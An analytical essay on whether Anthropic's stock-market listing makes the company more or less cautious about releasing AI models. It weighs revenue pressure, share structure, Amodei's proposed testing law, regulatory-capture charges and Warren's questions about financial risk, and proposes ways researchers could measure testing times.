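The worry is that executives will release a model too early to avoid missing a quarter's revenue forecast. Sharma, who advises on AI standards, imagines a company that has promised customers a launch and already reserved computing power for it. The safety team wants more tests, but the sales team wants to go ahead. He thinks investors should ask who can stop the launch, what happens to executives who bypass the rules, and whether the company could afford a 90-day delay.

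Anthropic could afford to delay a model. Its revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delay cost it that much revenue in one quarter, the loss would be less than 5% of the $117 billion it kept from its November share sales. This is the best argument that going public makes caution easier, because a company about to run out of money has a strong reason to release whatever it has. But Anthropic could also use the money to train its next model sooner, and its market value could fall by far more than the lost revenue if investors took a delay as a sign of slower growth.

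Private companies face pressure too. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that one of them blamed "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". That is one side's account, but OpenAI had no public shareholders at the time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. That would give it a reason to hurry whether or not its shares were publicly traded.

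Defenders of the listings reply that founders and trustees can ignore an angry market. Jay Ritter's data give this some support, suggesting that investors don't always punish founders they can't remove. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the share structure may not have caused the better returns, because the most promising companies may be the ones that can insist on such terms.

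A bigger weakness is that this defence works only if the people in control want to be careful. Musk is better protected from shareholders than Anthropic's founders are, because no trust elects most of his board. He has that protection whether he delays a risky model or rushes one out.

Listing makes some disclosure compulsory. As a private company, Anthropic could choose much of what it told the public. It must now publish results every quarter, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a near miss that frightened the safety team might affect revenue too little to qualify.

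### Amodei's call for a slowdown during the share sale

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower frontier development in September, while the company was preparing to list. He wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless", but that refusing to build it would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he opposed a general pause but proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

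On one reading, Amodei accepted a real disadvantage, because investors who pay 22 times annualised revenue are paying for fast growth, and he was asking the government for the power to slow it. He also made political enemies just before the sale. In October, Republican senator Bernie Moreno called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). On the day trading began, Amodei said that business and political pressure would not set the pace of the company's work, EconoTimes reported.

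David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often by supporting rules that newer competitors can't afford to follow. Anthropic already employs people to test its models, and it could now survive a three-month wait more easily than a start-up. A company that warns that AI is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that its product is powerful.

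Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call. They would be unlikely to support rules that helped only Anthropic, but all four could benefit from rules that kept smaller developers out. Both readings could be partly right, since a rule can cost Anthropic money while costing weaker rivals more.

Anthropic could answer Sacks by adopting the waiting period on its own. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That fits Sacks's charge, but it also fits a sincere belief that pausing alone would just let rivals get ahead. The details of any law would help distinguish the two explanations. Start-ups would have little to fear from a law that applied only to the few companies training the most powerful models.

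### Warren's letter on financial risk

On October 27, the day after Anthropic published its prospectus, Warren wrote to Amodei with questions about AI safety and the financial system. She asked whether the company's safety controls matched its models' abilities and how the IPO would affect the risks, according to *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026). She also asked about spending commitments that Anthropic can't cancel, and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She wanted answers by November 3. Anthropic priced its shares two weeks after that deadline, with no public sign that the letter had changed the timetable.

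Warren had been raising the financial question since January, when she led a group of lawmakers in asking the Treasury to investigate AI companies' growing debts, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Debt can spread losses in a way that shares usually don't. If Anthropic's share price halves, its shareholders lose money, but Anthropic owes them nothing. If Anthropic can't pay a supplier that borrowed to build data centres, the supplier may fail to repay its own lenders. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements and cut off its access to computing.

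The IPO reduced this danger, because Anthropic doesn't have to pay back the money it raised. Warren's concern applies more to what the company does next. If it uses the new money to support larger commitments, a sudden drop in demand for AI could hurt more lenders than it would have before the sale. The answer to her question about independent customers would help show how likely such a drop is.

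The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) went further than Warren. It argued that a company that discloses a risk of catastrophe should not sell shares until a public authority can assess that risk or stop deployment. But Anthropic had already been releasing models for years with private money, so blocking its IPO would not have stopped it from releasing more.

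### What would show an effect?

After only a few weeks of trading, it is too early to tell whether listing has made Anthropic less careful. The company has not yet reported a quarter's results as a public company, so its executives haven't had to choose between a safety delay and meeting a revenue forecast that investors are watching. A fall in the share price wouldn't answer the question either, because investors sold AI stocks for many other reasons in November.

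Researchers could get better evidence by measuring how long Anthropic tests each model before release and how often it releases models just before a quarter ends. Shorter tests of increasingly capable models would support the critics, unless better testing tools explained the change. The defenders would have strong evidence if Anthropic delayed an important model, missed its forecast and kept to the decision while its shares fell, or if the Trust overruled the founders and its decision stood.

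Altman gave safety as a reason for postponing OpenAI's listing. For the few months until OpenAI lists, researchers can roughly compare its testing with that of Anthropic and SpaceX, which are already listed. If testing times shrank only at the two listed companies, the listings would be one possible cause. If they shrank at all three, competition between the developers would be a more likely cause.
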